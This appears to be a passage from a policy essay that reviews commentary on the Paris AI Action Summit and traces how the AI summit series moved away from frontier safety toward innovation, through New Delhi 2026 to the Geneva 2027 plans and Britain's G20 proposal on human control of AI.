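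Thierer is right that the speech contained an offer to Europe, which many hostile accounts pass over. His history is less reliable, because the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged severe risks but did not commit anyone to a pause. Thierer also never says whether those risks are real, and anyone arguing for changing the default should address the evidence in the International AI Safety Report.

Competition with China can also be an argument for keeping the focus on safety. Gregory Allen, who directs AI work at CSIS, told NPR that there was some reason to worry about overregulation, but that "throwing out the baby with the bathwater" on safety and security could give China an opening to lead (Shivaram 2025). He also discussed the speech and the European response in a CSIS podcast, *Unpacking the AI Action Summit* (2025). The summit provided some evidence for his concern. Caroli reports that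 China announced its own counterpart to the safety institutes, and Chinese experts at the summit called for cooperation on AI risk.

### The dispute over safety

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, attended the summit, and his account of it for RUSI was the harshest. He wrote that discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups that wanted to present emerging security threats or company safety frameworks had to organise events at short notice in hotels around Paris. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. The opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. He admitted that he and others in the field had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

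Campos and Touzet, also writing for RUSI, described banners in the main hall with the words "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They feared an "AI safety winter", a phrase modelled on the "AI winters" in which funding and interest in AI collapsed. They argued that safety work was losing political support just when it was most necessary, with capabilities rising quickly, researchers unable to reliably control the systems, and an investment race about to increase the danger. They also saw hopeful signs, including good research at the side events and early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The final code, published in July 2025, kept a chapter on the safety and security of the most advanced models.

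Torchio and Tasin, at the European Policy Centre, called Macron's wider agenda "commendable" and welcomed a combination of safety and growth, but objected that the growth had come without the safety. They are usually counted on the same side because they wrote of the summit's "real failures".

The Oxford authors called the same change "a welcome shift". They objected to "AI safety" as a heading for policy because it had drawn attention to existential threats, and they preferred the Paris statement's concern for human rights, inclusion, sustainability and work. Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the DiploFoundation, was more positive still, calling the summit "a leap forward" in an essay on eTrade for all, a site on digital trade and development. The essay was originally titled *The Paris AI Summit: A Diplomatic Failure or a Strategic Success?*, according to CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts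 focus to innovation, employment, and public good*. Kurbalija pointed out that the signatories merely "noted" the companies' safety commitments, which in diplomatic language falls just short of ignoring them. He approved because he thought speculative long-term dangers had displaced concern about jobs, consumer protection and monopoly.

The transcript of Vance's speech does not support Kurbalija's portrayal of him as an ally against "longtermist" thinking. Vance never distinguished long-term risks from immediate ones. He objected to safety regulation in general, and the laws he named protect people from immediate risks.

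### Which risks did Paris drop?

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for three concerns: frontier safety, present harms and national security. They fared differently.

The critics are right that frontier safety lost its place on the official programme, and three separate accounts support them. Campos and Touzet report that the organisers left out any follow-up with the companies that had made the Seoul commitments. Caroli adds that even the companies that had published frameworks did not present them at the summit and showed new products instead. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, who also attended, told The Cipher Brief that risks had been pushed aside. "Excised" is too strong a word for the whole event, however, because Caroli found loss of human control a lively subject at the side events, where Bengio seemed to be everywhere. The research and the companies' paperwork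 continued, but companies no longer had to account for themselves in front of governments, and the side events do not replace that.

The move away from frontier safety mostly brought present harms more mentions, not the added protection that some people had hoped for. The arguments of Kurbalija and of Tasioulas and colleagues at Oxford implied that present harms would gain what frontier safety lost. The summit's statement does list rights, work and inclusion among its concerns, and Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch thought the sustainability of AI had become a lasting topic in international politics. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" too, and Nicolás Grossman of the Global Center on AI Governance reported in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) that some participants saw ethics and human rights slipping down the agenda, though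 several side events took them up. In the same week, Macron left rights out of his description of the European model, Vance attacked two laws that protect them, and the Commission abandoned the liability directive. Tasioulas and colleagues mention the directive's end and call the summit a missed opportunity.

National security gained prominence. It was the only kind of danger that Vance treated as real, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, devoted a podcast to whether this was a formal shift from safety to security. Caroli heard rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop the word "safety" as well, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

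When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it retreated mainly from work on present harms rather than from frontier safety. The government announced the change on 14 February and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Most of those are frontier risks. Loss of control fits less easily under "security", though Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

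Ó hÉigeartaigh saw an advantage in the narrower focus. Testing a few advanced models for security risks requires no broad regulation of society, so it threatens Vance's programme much less, and he thought no international cooperation could succeed without the Americans. He proposed that Britain and the United States, which had the strongest technical expertise, should test models together and bring in allies later, while countries such as Singapore kept talking to China. This is a realistic way to preserve the technical work of Bletchley, but it would leave that work to a few governments and the companies whose models they test, and exclude most of the hundred countries that came to Paris.

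## What did they expect for the summit series, and what followed?

Ó hÉigeartaigh no longer expected the summits to do much for frontier safety. Other authors wanted to repair the series, split it in two, or drop it. Governments have since held one more summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and chosen hosts for 2027 and 2028, so most of what these authors expected can now be checked.

### The advice of early 2025

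Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits because Paris had produced so little. They preferred to work through existing commitments: the UN's Global Digital Compact, its promised scientific panel, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body hosted by the OECD. Caroli does not name the officials or say how many there were, so her report is evidence of how some officials felt, not of any government's policy.

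Torchio and Tasin gave the opposite advice, calling engagement in the series "the best hope" for international coordination on AI regulation and safety. They argued that Europe still had partners in Brazil, India and China, which had all acknowledged the risks of AI, even if Washington had lost interest. But the host chooses the agenda, and they gave no reason to expect the next hosts to choose safety.

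Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, thought it would be a mistake to try to steer India's summit back to Bletchley's aims. He argued that a single meeting on faster AI, extreme risk and social inclusion would confuse problems that people understand better separately, set the communities behind each cause against one another, and weaken the results for all of them. He expected rival powers to agree first on keeping advanced models out of the hands of criminals and other non-state groups, since China, the United States and Britain all have far more digital infrastructure to protect than such groups do. He thought a serious incident might bring agreement closer.

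Campos and Touzet, also writing for RUSI, hoped to keep frontier safety in the summit series by running it in two tracks. They took the idea from *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that predates the Paris summit. Its thirty authors include Bengio, Google DeepMind staff and researchers at Chinese institutes, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

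Under the memo's proposal, Track 1 would cover the governance of the most advanced AI systems. Countries would qualify by criteria such as their AI capabilities or their legal authority over leading developers, and the leading companies would also take part. Its participants would set their own agenda, and political declarations would focus on Track 1 topics. Track 2 would cover uses of AI in the public interest, with a longer guest list and an agenda set by the host. A small permanent secretariat and a "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts would provide continuity, and officials would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

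Those interim meetings address the failure after Seoul, when governments let the deadline for risk thresholds pass without comment. But letting Track 1 countries also choose the hosts from among themselves would be politically difficult. Most governments would be attending a summit whose venue and main business a small group had decided, and it is hard to see why India, for example, would have wanted to host on those terms.

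Campos and Touzet suggested that if the two tracks failed, a new forum could be modelled on the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear technology. Governments sent technical staff to Geneva to share knowledge about civilian uses, and these exchanges drew attention to nuclear safety and opened a channel between Cold War rivals. On this model, a summit's interest in the benefits of AI need not hinder safety, provided that the participants are technical experts.

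In their Brookings essay, Kerry and colleagues opposed a central AI regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both proposed. Their model was the internet, where no central body governs the whole and traffic takes another path when a connection fails. They argued that overlapping forums duplicate some work, but that one failure does not stop everything and governments can see which approaches succeed.

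Their main example was the Hiroshima process. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then built a system for companies to report how they follow the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting it. The analogy with the internet is limited, because internet traffic can change course only when networks share common protocols, and governments in 2025 disagreed about whether safety was a problem at all. The closest equivalent to those protocols that Kerry and colleagues offer is technical standards, which can work across different legal systems but cannot settle that disagreement.

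### New Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. A month after Paris, Sinha (2025) predicted in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit* that the Indian government would focus on innovation, investment and access for poorer countries, and would avoid scrutiny of its own weak legal protections. Sinha also expected it to treat the summit as a prestige project for showing off India's public digital systems. The forecast was accurate about the agenda. Sinha based it on how India had acted as chair of the G20, the group of the largest economies, well before Trump returned to office.

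Estimates of the summit's attendance vary by a factor of two. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000 people, Alanoca and Okolo give 600,000 recorded participants, and Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar spoke of half a million. None of them explains where the number comes from. Even the lowest figure is about 300 times the attendance in Paris.

The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported on 22 February that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026), as an Indian embassy published it, lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The additional country is Bangladesh, which joined late. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterwards, bringing the total to 91. The official list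 includes the United Kingdom (number 85) and the United States (number 86), the two governments that refused to sign in Paris.

The wording of the New Delhi declaration helps to explain why the United States endorsed it. The declaration leaves out the Paris statement's references to the United Nations, gender equality and linguistic diversity, and reduces the environment mostly to energy efficiency. It promises respect for national sovereignty and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept this kind of non-binding cooperation. That is possible, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", and his delegation was there to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models. The endorsement is better evidence that Washington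 found the wording acceptable than that it has become more interested in cooperating.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with what its ministers had said. They had faulted the Paris statement for lacking clarity on global governance and for neglecting national security, yet the New Delhi declaration proposes no arrangements for global governance and does not contain the phrase "national security". The government may have changed its mind in a year, but its decision to sign in New Delhi strengthens the suspicion that the American position influenced its decision in Paris.

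The New Delhi text is even weaker on safety than the Paris statement. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures, and a shared, open collection of testing tools and good practice. The text sets no task for frontier developers and does not mention the earlier summits.

### What observers made of it

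Both Brookings assessments see the summit series moving away from safety. The March piece calls the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and sees it as the culmination of a shift towards spreading AI around the world. Alanoca and Okolo, writing in April, say it continued the shift in Paris away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI champions.

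They differ on how much remains. The March paper, under the heading "AI safety abides", points out that Bengio presented a new International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, that several groups discussed how to test models, and that the renamed American institute still convened the international network of such institutes. This is true, but mostly concerns work that began before Paris and continued alongside the summits.

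Alanoca and Okolo were more concerned about who was heard. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who noted that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. Nelson said this on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room, in the last session of the last day. Ó hÉigeartaigh had described the safety discussions in Paris in nearly the same way. Alanoca and Okolo add that events outside the official programme, such as AI Safety Connect, have become more organised. The series therefore now has two tracks, but frontier safety specialists are on the unofficial one, the reverse of what the Oxford memo proposed.

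Cuéllar, who attended all four summits, was more sympathetic in *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, an interview with Carnegie India (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026). He called the change of direction in Paris "predictable and reasonable", in part because Europeans no longer wanted the world to see them chiefly as regulators. People in New Delhi asked about crop yields, public services and jobs, and he argued that a worldwide conversation about risk is impossible unless it also covers what billions of people hope to gain. He answered the complaint that summits are photo opportunities by citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as an example of progress that took many unimpressive meetings.

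The Oxford memo draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Montreal Protocol, attributing the protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope. The protocol also bound its members, unlike anything the AI summits have produced. Cuéllar lists as achievements the network of safety institutes, the UN's scientific panel, the companies' safety frameworks, and transparency laws in California and New York. None of these came from Paris or New Delhi. The only product of Paris he singles out is ROOST, a project that builds free online-safety tools for smaller companies. He also concedes that no system yet ensures that, before release, developers test every model that could help someone make a weapon.

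### Geneva and the other forums

Switzerland offered to host a summit barely four months after Paris, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Swissinfo reported that the Swiss president confirmed the offer in New Delhi and said the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028. Japan has expressed interest in a later one, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

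The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives it two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of preparations. The main event is expected to cost about six million Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda.

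This plan gives safety more prominence than the New Delhi summit did. But safe use is a broader and milder subject than frontier safety, which also covers how companies build and test models before anyone uses them. Cuéllar hopes that countries will use Geneva to share methods of testing whether models deceive people or escape control, which is possible under the Swiss plans but not guaranteed.

Meanwhile, the United Nations has kept the promise that the Paris signatories repeated. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" was one of its four themes. Guterres named safety and "red lines" among his four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development.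 The UN's scientific panel of forty experts, co-chaired by Bengio, presented its first report at the meeting. Like the International AI Safety Report, it makes no policy recommendations.

The UN's consultations before the meeting also help to explain why the summits drifted away from safety. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Because governments are the summits' hosts and principal guests, the summits will tend towards what governments prefer, whoever is president of France or the United States.

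Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among experts, who had mixed views of this activity. Several thought the UN meeting gave poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract, and some pointed out that the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. China and the United States are also building their own groups. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, have signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American group, Pax Silica, has 24 signatories and deals with supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Several of the experts feared that the two groups together would harden the division between the blocs.

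The latest proposal on frontier safety comes from Britain, whose Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, first offered in September 2026 to broker a global agreement through its 2027 G20 presidency (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries should rally behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The planned "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human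 control, calls for global action*, 2026).

These are the concerns of the Bletchley summit, and Britain, which founded the series, is now taking them to the G20, though the plan is so far only a proposal. It chose the G20 partly for convenience, since it will chair the group in 2027 and will not host the AI summit. The G20 also includes the United States and China, whose support the plan needs, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026).

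### How the forecasts turned out

The summits continued, whether or not the European officials ever asked for them to end, and the EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The officials did get the UN panel they preferred. But the summits, which have hosts named through 2028, now have a more secure future than the UN dialogue.

The series did not become the orderly institution that the Oxford memo had recommended. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a follow-up from July, found that it still depended on informal arrangements, agendas set by the hosts and an improvised secretariat. They again argued for two tracks. The series came closest to following the memo by naming hosts early, since the memo had recommended that countries choose them two years ahead.

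Safety has not returned to the centre of the summits. Torchio and Tasin were right that the series could still bring in India, Brazil and China, but those countries have not used it to coordinate on regulation or frontier risk. The Geneva summit could still change this. Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted the New Delhi summit more accurately, though nobody tested his claim that trying to restore Bletchley's aims would have made things worse.

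Much of the safety work did move elsewhere, as he had recommended. His argument that Washington would accept a narrow focus on security has held up particularly well. In May 2026 the American institute announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and in June Trump signed an order for voluntary government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days early. But these are national arrangements, and he wanted an international channel. His suggestion that an incident might change minds is harder to judge. Burnham said on 30 November that AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack on a British ministry the week before, but he had already proposed a global agreement in September.

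Kerry and colleagues were right that no central body would emerge and that a bad summit would not stop work elsewhere. Their favourite example, the Hiroshima reporting system, is now somewhat less convincing. Officials updated it in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in June did not mention it. The network also lacks a replacement for the Seoul process. Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders know little about how the leading companies manage risk beyond what those companies choose to publish. The G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives, but the subjects were regulation, networks and infrastructure.

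### What Paris changed

The Paris summit's agenda predates Trump's first hundred days, though Alanoca and Okolo describe the summit as a product of them. South Korea had begun to widen the series in 2024, while Biden was president, and the Oxford memo of January 2025 already described the French programme as ranging well beyond advanced AI. India's interest in access for poorer countries was older still. Paris and New Delhi would probably have been broad summits about opportunity under any American president.

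The change of government in Washington removed the most powerful supporter of Bletchley's approach. The new administration would have opposed UN language and binding rules wherever the summit had met. A different administration would probably have signed the Paris statement and might have asked for a stronger passage on safety, though France would have resisted.

France is most clearly responsible for the lack of follow-up on the Seoul commitments. The organisers did not need anyone's permission to ask the companies to present their safety frameworks. Such a session would have required very little of France, and it would have given India and Switzerland a precedent to follow.
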